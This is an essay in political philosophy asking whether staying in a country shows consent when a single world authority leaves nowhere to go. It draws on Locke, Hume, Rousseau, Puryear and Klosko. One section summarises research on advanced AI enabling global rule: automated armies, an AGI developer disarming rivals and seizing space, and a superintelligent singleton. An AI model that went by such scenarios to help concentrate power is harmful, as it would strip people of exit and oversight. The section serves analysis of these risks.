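# Exit, secession and legitimacy when no alternative polity exists

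## Exit, legitimacy and a world with no outside

People who object to their government can, in principle, leave and live under another one. Philosophers have used that fact to explain why governments have authority over those who stay, and historians and economists have used it to explain why rulers hold back from some abuses. A single authority over the whole world, whether a world state or an order that advanced AI made possible, would remove that option, which raises the question of how much of those arguments would still hold.

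In the first volume of *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), the English historian Edward Gibbon wrote that he thought the division of Europe into independent states was good for liberty. A modern tyrant had to reckon with the example of other rulers, the advice of allies and the fear of enemies, and anyone who displeased him could cross a border and find refuge, a new livelihood and "the freedom of complaint". Rome had no such rivals or refuges, so once the empire had fallen into one man's hands, the world became "a safe and dreary prison for his enemies".

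Gibbon thought such a world could be governed well. In the same chapter, he judged that the human race was happiest and most prosperous between the death of the emperor Domitian and the accession of Commodus, when good emperors ruled absolutely. But it troubled him that this happiness depended on the character of one man, since the senate and the laws could display an emperor's virtues but not correct his vices. The lack of exit therefore matters under good rulers as well as bad ones. People cannot escape a bad ruler, and it is unclear what entitles even a good one to rule people who never had another choice.

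Rome was not completely closed either. Parthia, the rival empire to the east, was a real outside, but it was little use to anyone who could not reach it. Elsewhere beyond the frontiers, a fugitive would find ocean, deserts, hostile tribes or dependent kings who would gladly hand him back. In a footnote, Gibbon mentions a Roman knight who tried to flee to Parthia in the reign of Tiberius. The authorities stopped him in the straits of Sicily, and Tiberius thought the example so harmless that he did not bother to punish him.

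### Exit and voice

Exit means leaving the reach of an authority. The most familiar form is emigration, in which a person moves to another state and the old state keeps its land and its power over everyone who remains. A person may also renounce membership without moving, by giving up citizenship or declaring that the rules no longer apply to her. This achieves little on its own, because states tax and police the people on their land whether or not they are citizens.

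Secession is the withdrawal of a group together with its territory. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on secession describes the classic case as an attempt to create a new state in part of an existing one. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation*, an essay on the philosopher Allen Buchanan's work, reports his contrast between secession and revolution. Revolutionaries want to overthrow the government or change its basic character, while secessionists can leave the government as it is and deny only its authority over themselves and the land they occupy. Secession is in this respect a more modest challenge than revolution, but it takes territory from the state, which emigration does not.

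A more drastic course is to move somewhere no state governs, whether in wilderness, at sea or eventually in space. Internal exit, by contrast, is movement between regions or communities under the same highest authority. Someone who moves from Texas to California escapes the laws of Texas but remains under the federal government. Internal exit can therefore be a remedy for bad local government, but it is not a way to escape the highest authority.

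Voice is the attempt to change an authority from within, by voting, protest, petition or bargaining. The economist Albert Hirschman made the pairing of exit and voice famous. Each can help the other. Gibbon's refugee, for example, can complain freely because he has left.

### Legitimacy and political obligation

Legitimacy is an authority's moral right to make and enforce rules. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the word also has a descriptive sense, going back to the sociologist Max Weber, in which a regime is legitimate if its subjects believe in it. Belief is a weak test for a world authority, which might control the schools and news that shape its subjects' beliefs. The moral sense separates a right to rule from *de facto* authority, the ability to issue commands that people obey. An authority with no rivals anywhere would have more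 complete *de facto* authority than any state has had, but that alone would not show that it had a right to rule.

Thomas Hobbes held that a sovereign's authority can rest on a promise to obey a threatening power, and that it lasts as long as the sovereign protects the subjects. A conqueror of the whole planet who kept the peace would meet that standard even if no one could leave. Exit becomes relevant on views closer to John Locke's, which make political power depend on the consent of the governed.

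A second disagreement is over whether a just authority can be illegitimate. John Rawls holds that just institutions are always legitimate, although legitimate ones may be unjust. Philip Pettit holds that a just state can be illegitimate. A state is just, in his view, if its social order secures its citizens against domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. On Rawls's view, a world authority that proved it was just would also prove it was legitimate, but on Pettit's, its subjects could accept that its laws were just and still question its right to impose them.

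Political obligation concerns the subjects' side of the relation between a state and its subjects. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Political Obligation* (2007) equates it with a moral duty to obey the law of one's country, and distinguishes it from legal obligation, which is whatever the law in force requires. Even a tyranny creates legal obligations. George Klosko, in *The Moral Obligation to Obey the Law*, writes that theorists have traditionally understood the duty as independent of content, meaning that subjects should obey the law because it is the law. People have reason not to commit murder whether or not the law forbids it, but a political obligation would also give them a reason to pay a tax they consider foolish.

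Most philosophers probably think that citizens of a legitimate state have a political obligation to obey it, but some hold that a state may be entitled to issue commands that its citizens have no duty to obey. If so, an argument from exit could establish a state's legitimacy without establishing political obligation.

### The singleton

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *World Government* (2006) defines world government as all humankind united under one common political authority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a broader concept, the singleton, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published in a journal in 2006). A singleton is a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Its powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation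 and the allocation of territory.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to thwart. The machine might be almost invisible in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions. A singleton may contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does.

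A singleton may even lack a government. Bostrom imagines a moral code that instructs its followers to favour other followers. If enough people adopt the code and can check who complies, everyone else does better by joining, and the code spreads until it is universal. If it is detailed enough to coordinate the behaviour of the whole world, it is a singleton. This is the most awkward case for exit, because the world could still have two hundred independent states, and a person could move freely among them without ever leaving the reach of the code.

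A world government need not be a singleton. Bostrom does not count a government of the Earth as one if it has independent space colonies within reach, because it would have neighbours it did not control.

A singleton is attractive because it could solve problems that independent powers cannot, above all arms races. Bostrom's account of the danger closely resembles Gibbon's. When one state among many goes wrong, other states may overtake it, intervene in it or provide a model for reformers. Their inventions may also reach it, and some of its people may emigrate. None of this could happen in a bad singleton. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies within itself to reduce the risk. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

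### Three degrees of closure

A world can be more or less closed. In a world of many states, which is roughly the present situation, governments cover the land. A person can leave any particular state if another will admit her, but she can hardly live outside all of them.

When a single government rules everyone who lives in society but some places remain unclaimed, people can leave the government only by leaving almost everybody else too. The Roman Empire, as Gibbon described it, came close to this, with deserts and ocean beyond its borders.

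A world has no outside when every place a person could live is under the same highest authority. This depends on the authority's reach, so an empty region that no official has ever visited is still inside if the authority could find and fetch anyone it wanted there.

| Form of exit | Many states | One authority, open frontier | No outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emigration | To any state that admits the migrant | No other state to go to | None |
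| Renouncing membership | Effective mainly together with a move | Effective only together with a move to the frontier | Only as far as the authority allows |
| Secession | Produces one more state among many | Produces a second state, if the authority lets go | Only by permission, which the authority can withdraw |
| Leaving the state system | Very few places | The frontier | None |
| Internal exit | Available | Available | Available, if the authority permits movement |

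Secession fits awkwardly in the last column. A region that left permanently and could defend itself would be an outside, so the world would no longer lack one. As long as the authority can retake the region, the region is independent only because the authority allows it.

Older writers doubted that a world government could prevent exit forever, because they expected distance and resistance to weaken its control. Immanuel Kant thought laws would lose their force as a government extended its range, so that a universal despotism would eventually lapse into anarchy. Rawls followed him, arguing that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire in which regions and peoples fought to get free.

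Writers on advanced AI take the possibility of a world with no outside seriously because AI might remove weaknesses that limit rulers' power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) observe that even dictators depend on supporters who can desert them, and that automated armies and bureaucracies would end this dependence. They describe two routes to global government. One country or coalition might become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers might agree to stronger common institutions to manage very fast technological change. With no rival states, a global government's constitution could last for an extremely long time. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, examines the first route. Whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) would by default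 control what it does. If AGI then led quickly to systems far beyond human ability, its owners might disarm other powers, stop them from building their own and seize the resources of space. The note calls this speculative and says it depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the progress is. Other countries might also win access by threatening war or withholding parts for chipmaking. Space matters because it is the last place left to expand into. In a 2026 discussion for Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson consider whether the United States, with perhaps 99% of the world's launch capacity, could keep its rivals out of space. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) disagrees with the whole picture. Under the heading "The Singleton Fallacy", it argues that AI development has become distributed and competitive, and that openly released models keep improving outside any one company's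 control. This is a good reason to doubt that one company will gain a permanent lead, but a weaker objection to the possibility of global government by agreement.

### Three jobs for exit

Writers who appeal to exit give it three different jobs, and the conditions for each are different.

One use of the possibility of exit is to show that those who stay consent. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates, under sentence of death in 399 BCE, refuses to escape from Athens partly on the ground that his long residence there amounts to an agreement with its laws. Locke later treated presence in a territory as tacit consent, and David Hume answered with the case of a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can leave only by leaping into the ocean. To show consent this way, each person whose consent is in question must have been able to leave, even if others could.

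Exit may also restrain rulers, who have reason to govern better if they would otherwise lose people and wealth. Only some people need to be able to leave, provided that losing them would hurt the ruler, and those who stay benefit too. By contrast, Tiberius could ignore the Roman knight because one fugitive was no threat.

Exit's remaining function is to protect the individual. A dissident who slips across a border is safe even if the ruler never notices and nobody at home benefits, provided her destination takes her in and refuses to send her back. Gibbon's dependent kings did not offer that protection.

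Exit can serve one of these functions without serving another. A government may act cautiously because the rich could quickly move their money abroad, while the poor, who cannot afford to leave, have not consented to its rule by staying. Gibbon's case for a divided Europe relies on restraint and refuge, and does not appeal to consent.

If there is no other polity to leave for, exit from the common authority cannot serve any of its three functions, but each has a possible substitute. People might express consent by a vote or an oath. Courts and elections might restrain the authority. A person in danger might find shelter in a protected zone, a territory whose self-government the common authority has promised not to override. These substitutes all operate inside the order they are meant to limit, and there is no foreign power to enforce them, though MacAskill and Moorhouse think that advanced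 AI might itself make some promises binding.

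## The argument that staying is consenting

Few people ever swear allegiance to a government, but nearly everyone lives under one. The residence theory turns this fact into an argument for authority. Adults who object to a state can leave it, so those who stay have consented to it. Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, gave the theory that name and defended it against its critics. Step by step, the argument is:

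1. Nobody comes under a government's authority except by his or her own consent.
2. People can consent by what they do, without saying anything.
3. An adult who is free to leave a country and stays there thereby consents to its government.
4. Most adults are free to leave their country, and stay.
5. Most adults have therefore consented to their government.

The freedom to leave is what turns mere presence into a choice. The writers who first made the argument had particular destinations in mind.

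### The agreement in the *Crito*

Plato's *Crito* takes place in Socrates' cell shortly before his execution. Crito has friends ready to pay for his escape and people in Thessaly who will take him in. Socrates answers by imagining what the Laws of Athens would say to him if he ran. They give three reasons why he must obey: they are like parents to him, since his father and mother married under them; they provided for his education; and he has agreed to do as they command.

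Only the argument from agreement depends on exit. The Laws say that once an Athenian has come of age and seen how the city works, he may take his goods and move to a colony or any other city. If he knows how Athens administers justice and still stays, he "has entered into an implied contract" to obey. Instead of obeying, he may also convince the city that its commands are wrong, so the agreement includes voice as well as exit.

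Socrates is an unusually good case for this argument. He had seventy years to think it over, and nobody hurried, forced or deceived him. He often praised the governments of Sparta and Crete and could have moved to either. Apart from military service, he left Athens only once, to see the games at the Isthmus. Even at his trial he could have proposed banishment as his penalty, but he said he preferred death. The Laws say that he has acknowledged the agreement more than any other Athenian. They add that the lame and the blind were no more stationary than he was, but the comparison is awkward because a blind man's staying at home is very weak evidence of his opinion of the government.

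Under a single world authority, the Laws could still appeal to upbringing and education and invite citizens to persuade them. But they could no longer offer citizens the choice of leaving for a colony or another city, and without that choice, Socrates' seventy years in Athens would not show that he preferred it to anywhere else.

### Locke's two outsides

John Locke rejected the idea that birth and upbringing make anyone a subject. In *Of the Beginning of Political Societies*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can place them under political power. He held that a father cannot promise obedience on behalf of his son. A child is born a subject of no country and may choose which government to join on reaching the age of discretion. Locke thought people overlook this consent because they give it separately,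 as each comes of age, and not "in a multitude together".

Locke's opponents objected that everyone is born under some government, so nobody is free to begin a new one. Locke replied that history was full of people who had withdrawn from the government they were born under and set up another elsewhere. Small commonwealths had multiplied in this way "as long as there was room enough", until the stronger swallowed the weaker. If birth bound people permanently, he argued, there would never have been so many little kingdoms, "but only one universal monarchy". Under a world government, people could no longer leave and set up a new government elsewhere, which Locke had cited as evidence of natural freedom. That would not prove him wrong about the freedom itself, since he knew that strong states absorb weak ones.

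Locke requires very little for tacit consent. Anyone who has "any possession or enjoyment" of a government's territory consents to obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. This includes a landowner, a lodger who stays for a week, a traveller on the highway and ultimately anyone within the territory. The obligation is also easy to end. An owner who has given only tacit consent may sell his land or give it away, and is then free to join another commonwealth or to agree with others to begin a new one wherever they can find land "free and unpossessed".

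Locke therefore assumed that people who left could go either to another state or to empty land. A person who can move only to another state can choose between governments but cannot avoid having one. On empty land, people can start again on their own terms, if they can find companions and survive there. If both options disappeared, a landowner could still sell his land, but he would then be a lodger or a traveller under the same authority. The obligation that Locke said "begins and ends with the enjoyment" would last from adulthood until death.

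Even in Locke's own world, this exit allowed landowners to emigrate but not to secede. *Locke on Express and Tacit Consent* (Russell 1986) explains that land stays permanently under the government's jurisdiction, so an owner may leave but may not take his estate out of the state.

In Locke's account, anyone who consents expressly remains a subject for life, unless some calamity dissolves the government. Russell argues that Locke simply meant consent in spoken or written words, and finds it plausible that Locke was thinking of the oaths of allegiance that some people in seventeenth-century England had to take. Dietrich (2014), in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, points out that tacit consent has to be revocable, unlike express consent, but finds no persuasive reason in Locke why people could not expressly agree to more conditional terms.

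Russell also finds Locke inconsistent about inheritance. In one passage, a son who takes over his father's land gives only tacit consent, so he can later sell the land and emigrate. In another, he can take the land only by becoming a full member of the society, which requires express consent and binds him for life.

Locke also gives staying less weight than modern defenders of the residence theory do. He held that foreigners who spend their whole lives in a country must obey its laws but do not become members, because membership requires an express promise. On his view, a person who simply stays takes on only a duty to obey while she is there.

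### Rousseau's free state

Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), gave residence a larger role. He thought only the original compact requires unanimous consent. Those who oppose it when the state begins are left out of it and become "foreigners among citizens". Once the state exists, however, "residence constitutes consent". All later laws can pass by majority vote, and the outvoted must obey because they are parties to the contract.

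On Rousseau's account, the majority's decisions bind a person only if she is a party to the contract, and anyone born after the founding becomes a party by staying. If staying did not show consent, having a vote would not make those decisions binding on her. This is a difficulty for the suggestion that elections could replace exit under a world government, at least for those who accept Rousseau's account.

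Rousseau wrote in a note that residence implies consent only in a free state, because elsewhere "family, goods, lack of a refuge, necessity, or violence" may keep a man in a country against his will. His living there then does not by itself imply that he consents to the contract or to its violation.

A government can remove some of the obstacles on this list, by not using violence to hold people and by letting emigrants take their goods, but it cannot supply a refuge if there is no other country. Rousseau presumably thought that people in a free state would not face these obstacles, which is a reasonable assumption in a world of many states. It could fail under a world government that was free in every other respect, with fair elections and no guards at any border, because its citizens would still have no refuge. Rousseau did not discuss this case, but if the list explains why the state has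 to be free, residence would not show consent there either.

He also limited when people could leave. Following the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, he accepted that a man can renounce his membership and recover his natural liberty by leaving the country, but he considered it desertion to leave in order to escape serving the country when it needed him. The right to leave could therefore be suspended when people most wanted to use it.

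### Hume's objections

Hume's first objection to the residence theory, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), was that a man can give tacit consent only if he "imagines that the matter depends on his choice". People born under an established government generally think they owe it allegiance by birth, much as they owe duties to their parents, so Hume thought it absurd to infer that they had chosen it. He also found it strange that every adult should have consented when almost nobody, anywhere in the world, remembers doing so. The objection does not depend on leaving being difficult, so it applies even to a rich man who lives a mile from an open border, if it has never occurred to him that staying commits him to anything.

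Hume next asked whether a poor artisan is really free to emigrate if he knows no foreign language or customs and lives day to day on small wages. Other countries exist, and the law may allow him to leave, but he lacks the means. Money, language lessons and a willing host country would help him.

Hume compared an artisan who stays in his country to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he left it. He thought the artisan's staying showed no more consent to the prince than the man's remaining aboard shows to the captain. The passenger's position is the closest of Hume's cases to a world with no other polity to move to, because he did not choose to come aboard and has nowhere else to go.

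The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Authority* (2014) questions whether the ship example proves as much as Hume supposed. Agreements often bind people who made them because the alternative was terrible, as when people buy health insurance for fear of being without care, or soldiers promise to lay down their arms in return for their lives. The entry also suggests that the example gains some of its force from the kidnapping, since few people think that a state wrongs a baby by having jurisdiction over its birthplace. This second point is fair, and the example would be better if the passenger had come aboard through nobody's fault. The comparison with insurance and surrender is less convincing. The policyholder and the soldier each do something that expresses agreement, and the open question is whether fear cancels it, whereas the passenger has only failed to jump overboard.

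Finally, Hume considered rulers who forbid people to leave. He mentioned the knight from Gibbon's footnote, caught fleeing to the Parthians, and the ancient Muscovites, who banned all travel on pain of death. He thought a prince would be right to stop emigration if it threatened to depopulate his kingdom. Such a law takes away his subjects' choice, but Hume did not think it released them from their allegiance. If he was right, their allegiance never depended on the freedom to leave. Anyone who takes consent seriously can disagree. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reads Locke as holding that a government loses its legitimacy over time if it denies its citizens a right of exit or makes leaving very burdensome.

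Hume thought the "truest tacit consent" by residence came from a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler, government and laws. Nobody could consent this way under a world authority, because nobody could arrive from elsewhere. Hume also doubted that people could leave a ruler's authority by moving to Locke's vacant places, since a prince would go on claiming his emigrants as subjects.

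Dietrich argues that none of this refutes the principle of consent. Hume himself called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists, and objected only that it almost never does. In Dietrich's view, Hume has shown that existing states fail the test of consent, but that does not justify an easier test. To pass it, a state could formally ask its citizens whether they accept membership, or tell them that it will treat continued residence as approval. It would also have to let them emigrate, let groups secede, and set aside an area for those who want no state at all. Anyone who then stayed would have consented, even a lone socialist whose ideal republic does not exist because nobody else wants to join it. He has no right to conscript his neighbours, so the state has not denied him an option.

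A government that announces that everyone who stays on its territory consents assumes it already has some authority there, which is what the consent was supposed to establish. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes a board meeting at which the chair proposes a date and asks for objections, so that silence counts as agreement. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer imagined a window washer swinging in and making the same proposal. Silence would then mean nothing, because he has no standing to put the question. Locke has an answer, because he traced a government's standing to an original agreement among free people, which later generations merely renew by staying. That answer would not work for a world authority that began with conquest.

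### Intention and knowledge

Puryear reports that philosophers have almost universally abandoned theories based on actual consent, mainly because of the work of the American philosopher A. John Simmons, beginning with *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). Puryear sorts the standard objections under three conditions that an act must meet to count as consent:

- **Intention:** the person must intend to consent, or at least to communicate consent.
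- **Knowledge:** she must know that she is consenting and, in general terms, to what.
- **Liberty:** she must act voluntarily.

Critics argue that ordinary residence fails all three conditions for consent, because most people stay in their country without meaning anything by it, without knowing that staying is taken as consent, and with little alternative.

Puryear thinks that consent does not require the intention to consent. On a visit to Barbados, he came to a port terminal with a sign saying that anyone who entered was deemed to consent to screening or inspection. He read the sign, understood it and went in because he wanted to reach the streets of Bridgetown. He did not intend to be searched or to tell the officials that they could search him, but he could hardly have complained if they had. He would have had a complaint if there had been no sign, or if someone had pushed him through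 the door, so he concludes that knowledge and liberty matter to consent.

He also considers a man who tells the police that they may search his home, purely to avoid suspicion, but plans to turn them away when they arrive. The man has still consented. Simmons can accommodate this case more easily than the terminal example, because he later required only an intention to communicate consent, which the man had.

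Unlike visitors to the terminal, residents would be consenting without doing anything. Puryear addresses this difference by adapting an example from the philosopher Michael Huemer. The host of a party announces that anyone who stays past ten o'clock agrees to a cleaning charge on their credit card. One guest hears this and means to leave by ten, but she becomes absorbed in conversation and is still there at half past. Puryear thinks the host may charge her anyway, and that people can consent by not acting even when they don't intend the inaction.

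These examples seriously weaken the objection from intention. A critic could insist that walking past a sign one has read is already intentional consent in the ordinary sense, but then a resident who knew what her staying meant would also consent intentionally, and the dispute would move to what she knew. The party is a weaker model of the state in other respects. The host owns the house and may set terms for using it, but Brilmayer's window washer example casts doubt on whether a government has that relation to a country. A guest who leaves the party also has a home to go to, while a resident who leaves a state may not.

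Puryear concedes that most people may not realise that staying counts as consent, but replies that they only need to be in a position where they ought to realise it. Simmons had allowed something similar about a man who orders a meal without understanding that he will have to pay. If his ignorance is inexcusable, he owes the money. Harry Beran, an earlier defender of the theory, claimed that educated adults do know that remaining in a country when they come of age makes them full members of it. Simmons doubted this, and Puryear thinks he had a point, so Puryear relies instead on what people know about travel. He argues that educated adults understand that they submit to a government's authority when they enter its territory. It is then "a small step" to see that they also submit by remaining at home, and Puryear considers anyone who fails to take it inexcusably ignorant.

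The step is larger than he suggests. A traveller can know that the local police will enforce the local laws against her without thinking that she has given them the right to do so. A person at home can explain why the laws apply to her by saying that she was born there, which Hume said is the explanation most people accept. She may be mistaken, but her belief is not obviously negligent. A government could remove much of the doubt by telling everyone plainly what it takes their staying to mean, as Dietrich proposes. That would deal with ignorance even in a world with nowhere else to go, but it would not settle the question of the government's standing.

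Some writers who drop the intention condition require more awareness than Puryear does. According to *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, an unsigned set of study notes, Raz used an example much like the terminal, in which people who have been told a park's rules enter it simply to enjoy themselves. But on his definition, a person consents only if she acts believing that she is changing someone's rights or duties. A resident who has never considered the matter has no such belief, whatever she ought to have realised.

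The conditions for tacit consent can also be relaxed too far. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* offers a charitable reading of Locke on which anyone who lives in a reasonably just state and benefits from its laws ought to see that others expect her to obey them in return. Her neighbours may then reasonably interpret her staying as agreement. *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis 2017) more cautiously proposes treating tacit consent as a presumption that evidence can rebut. The encyclopedia entry points out that the charitable reading loses the freedom consent was supposed to give people to refuse for reasons of their own. If everyone who lives under decent laws counts as consenting because she ought to see that she should obey, her obligation rests mostly on a principle of fairness, which might apply equally to people who could never leave.

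The liberty condition is harder for the residence theory to meet. Simmons, whom Puryear quotes, argues that many people have few acceptable alternatives to staying where they are, that none of us has any alternative to "living in some state or other", and that all states make the same core demands. On his view, even the present world of many states fails to offer the choice the theory requires. Puryear answers that a person who wants to stay can do so voluntarily even if she could not have left.

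## Consent when there is nowhere else to go

The residence theory treats staying as consent because people could have left. Under an authority with no outside they could not have left, and the inference seems to fail. In steps, the argument is:

1. Staying under an authority counts as consent to it only if people can refuse at a cost they could reasonably bear.
2. To refuse, a person needs somewhere to live beyond the authority's reach.
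3. When there is no outside, no such place exists.
4. So when there is no outside, staying does not show consent.

The first two premises come from Hume's and Simmons's objections to the residence theory. Both wrote about states that had neighbours, so the argument extends their objections to a case they did not discuss.

The third premise is true by definition, so resisting the conclusion requires rejecting the first or the second. Puryear's defence of the residence theory gives a reason to reject the first. The second would be false if an authority let people refuse and remain where they were. The conclusion is also fairly narrow, because even if staying does not show consent, people might consent in another way, such as by taking an oath, or the authority might be legitimate without their consent.

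### The locked room

Puryear's claim that people can stay voluntarily even if they cannot leave depends on rejecting the disputed principle that nobody acts freely unless they could have done otherwise. He takes his main counterexample from Locke. A man wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and he would stay even if the door were open. Locke concluded that the man stays willingly although he cannot get out. In a variant modelled on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's examples, the door is unlocked, but a guard stands ready to lock it if the man tries to leave. He never tries, so the guard never acts, and it is hard to see how the guard's presence could make the man's staying less free.

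Simmons grants that a person can freely choose to spend the evening at home even if someone has secretly blocked the exits, but he denies that people consent when they stay only because they have no alternative. Puryear agrees, but thinks liberal democracies contain few such people. He borrows a contrast from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, who describes a person who climbs a tree to escape a flood and wants to be there only because the water is worse. Puryear argues that most residents of the United States, unlike the person in the tree, find living where they are attractive in itself. He guesses that fewer than ten percent want to leave and cannot.

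*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) discusses two cases from the philosopher Serena Olsaretti, who holds that an act is non-voluntary if the person does it because she has no acceptable alternative. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave, but she stays non-voluntarily because her only reason for staying is that she would die on the journey. Wendy's city is surrounded by a fence she cannot cross, so she is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she is content there. Colburn adds that the person's beliefs about her options matter. A bank manager who opens the safe because she thinks a robber's gun is loaded acts non-voluntarily even if the gun is empty.

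A contented subject of a world authority would be in Wendy's position. These cases show that someone can stay voluntarily even when they cannot leave, so the first premise would be mistaken if it were only about voluntariness.

But a person can stay somewhere willingly without consenting to anyone's authority. Suppose the jailer in Locke's example announces that staying in the locked room counts as agreeing to obey him. The visitor hears this and goes on talking to his friend. He stays voluntarily and knows how the jailer will interpret it, so he meets the two conditions for consent that Puryear accepts, liberty and knowledge. Puryear's account therefore seems to imply that the visitor has agreed to obey, which is very hard to believe. A visitor who despised the jailer would have had to stay too. Puryear's party example is more convincing because a guest who did not want to pay the cleaning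 charge could go home before ten. If the host had locked the front door at nine, he could hardly charge the guests who were happy to stay.

Puryear says he is claiming only that most residents willingly remain in their state, not that they willingly accept its authority. That weakens a reply he might make, that the visitor's desire to stay makes up for the locked door. In a world of many states, wanting to live in Portugal is at least a preference for one country over others, and countries differ partly in their governments. With nowhere else to go, a woman who wants to stay in her town near her sister would probably want that whoever ruled the world, so her desire is very weak evidence that she accepts the ruler.

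Puryear also concedes that staying is not consent for people who want to leave but cannot. When leaving is easy, most people who want to go will go, so those who remain are mostly willing, but when there is nowhere to go, the unwilling remain too. Even on Puryear's account, a world authority would lack the consent of its dissidents, the people it would be most likely to coerce. He makes a further exception for people whose desire to stay comes from brainwashing, or from conditioning that leaves them unable to respond to reasons for fleeing. He thinks patriotic schooling in democracies falls well short of this. A world authority could condition its subjects more heavily, and they would have no foreign country to compare it with.

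Puryear's examples require a small revision to the first premise. Staying counts as consent only if people who did not consent could have acted differently without unbearable hardship. Frankfurt's guard is not a counterexample to this version. The man is no less responsible for staying because the guard is there, but the guard could not cite the man's choice to stay as a reason he must obey, because the guard would never have let him leave.

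### A world already full of states

Simmons remarks that everyone has to live in some state or other. If this means that no existing state has its residents' consent, a world authority would be no less legitimate in this respect than France or Japan.

This is correct about people who want no government at all, but less convincing about people who object only to a particular one. A Norwegian who prefers Swedish law can move to Sweden, so if she stays, that is some evidence that she accepts Norway's terms where the two countries differ. It is not evidence that she accepts taxes, police and courts, because she would find those in Sweden too. Similarly, a worker in a town with a dozen employers may have no real choice about working, but her choice of employer is some evidence of which hours and wages she accepts. Her taking a job would not be evidence of this if the town had only one employer.

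Having a choice of rulers therefore differs in kind from having only one, but only for matters on which the rulers differ. If two hundred states all enforced the same code, as in Bostrom's example of a singleton without a government, people would have no choice about the code. Under a world authority, people who could move between regions might consent to a region's laws by staying there, but staying would not show that they consented to the laws that applied everywhere.

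Some philosophers accept that existing states lack their residents' consent. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes philosophical anarchism as the view that states are illegitimate and that there is no general duty to obey them, although it may not follow that anyone should abolish them. Simmons holds a version of this view. A philosophical anarchist could regard a world authority as another illegitimate state and still obey many of its laws for other reasons. Its subjects would have lost the option of moving to another state, but the authority would have any justification that existing states have.

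### The gunman and the hospital

If staying cannot show consent, an authority might instead ask everyone for an express promise. In *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, Klosko (1991) examined such proposals for ordinary states. Defenders of these proposals concede that few people have consented to existing governments, but think that states could change their institutions so that people would. The simplest proposal, "consent or leave", would require everyone to promise allegiance at eighteen or emigrate.

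Beran defended this choice as voluntary enough to create obligations, although emigrating can cost a person her career, family and culture. He argued that a promise can bind someone even if the alternative is terrible, and gave two examples. A man promises to follow a hospital's rules, which he dislikes, because he will die without treatment. An innocent woman charged with murder hires an expensive lawyer because a court will otherwise convict her. Beran held that both must do what they promised, because the power to make a binding promise gave each of them an extra option and so made them freer.

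Klosko agrees that these promises are binding but rejects the explanation. He imagines a gunman who threatens to shoot a woman unless she promises to bring him $10,000 the next day. Making the promise also gives her a valuable extra option, but she owes him nothing. The difference is that the gunman put her in danger to get the promise, while the hospital did not make the man ill and the lawyer did not bring the murder charge. Klosko requires that whoever receives a promise must not have created the predicament that induces it, a condition he calls independence. He tests it by altering the hospital case. An agent of the hospital infects the man with a virus that only that hospital can cure, and the hospital treats him in return for half his income for life. The man's need is as urgent as before, but his promise no longer binds him.

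According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks people can owe each other what they agreed to do even if one of them agreed under coercion, though she distinguishes owing in this sense from being morally required to do something. One objection in the entry is that it is unclear why a promise made at gunpoint should give anyone a reason to keep it. Even if Gilbert is right, her view does not support the residence theory, because it still requires people to commit themselves by an act of will, and a person may live in one place all her life without doing so.

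Klosko thinks "consent or leave" resembles the hold-up. The young person was living at home until the state made her choose between a promise and exile. To decide whether the state has created her predicament, he compares it with her situation before the state did anything to secure her promise. He sets this baseline at a life without any of the state's benefits, which earlier philosophers called the state of nature. This is generous to the state, since it allows the state to withhold its services from people who refuse to promise, but it does not allow the state to drive them out of the country.

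Klosko's condition has clear implications for a world authority, though he was not discussing one. The authority could not threaten anyone with exile, because it would have nowhere to send them. But it would control every alternative it offered, and it might be responsible for the absence of others. If it had conquered its rivals so that everyone would have to submit, it would resemble the hospital that spread the virus. If it had absorbed them to prevent a nuclear war, the lack of exit would be a side effect. Klosko admits that such cases are complex, but he favours a broad reading on which even a loose connection between the earlier act and the later demand violates independence.

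The hardest case for an opponent of world government is one in which the authority did nothing to eliminate the other states, perhaps because they collapsed or dissolved themselves by treaty. The authority would then resemble the only hospital in a region, and a patient's promise to such a hospital is binding.

But if the hospital used force to stop anyone from opening another, later patients would depend on it because of what it had done. Likewise, if a world authority stopped new independent polities from forming, people born after its founding would lack alternatives partly because of what it did during their lifetimes. The authority might have a good reason, such as keeping the peace, and that reason might even justify its rule. But its rule would then be justified whether or not anyone had promised to obey.

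### Refusing without leaving

An authority could try to make the second premise false by letting people refuse consent and stay where they are. Klosko considers several ways of doing this.

The mildest proposal comes from the political theorist Michael Walzer. At nineteen or twenty, people would either become citizens and accept conscription, or become "resident aliens at home", who give up political rights for life and serve in the military only in an emergency such as an invasion. This satisfies the independence condition, because those who refuse lose only privileges that the government created. Klosko doubts that losing the vote would worry many people, since about half of eligible Americans did not vote in presidential elections when he was writing. If many people became resident aliens, the burdens on the remaining citizens would grow, and more of them would make the same choice. Walzer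 also expects resident aliens to obey the law, pay taxes and defend the society from destruction, so people who expressly refused to consent would still have some of the most important political obligations.

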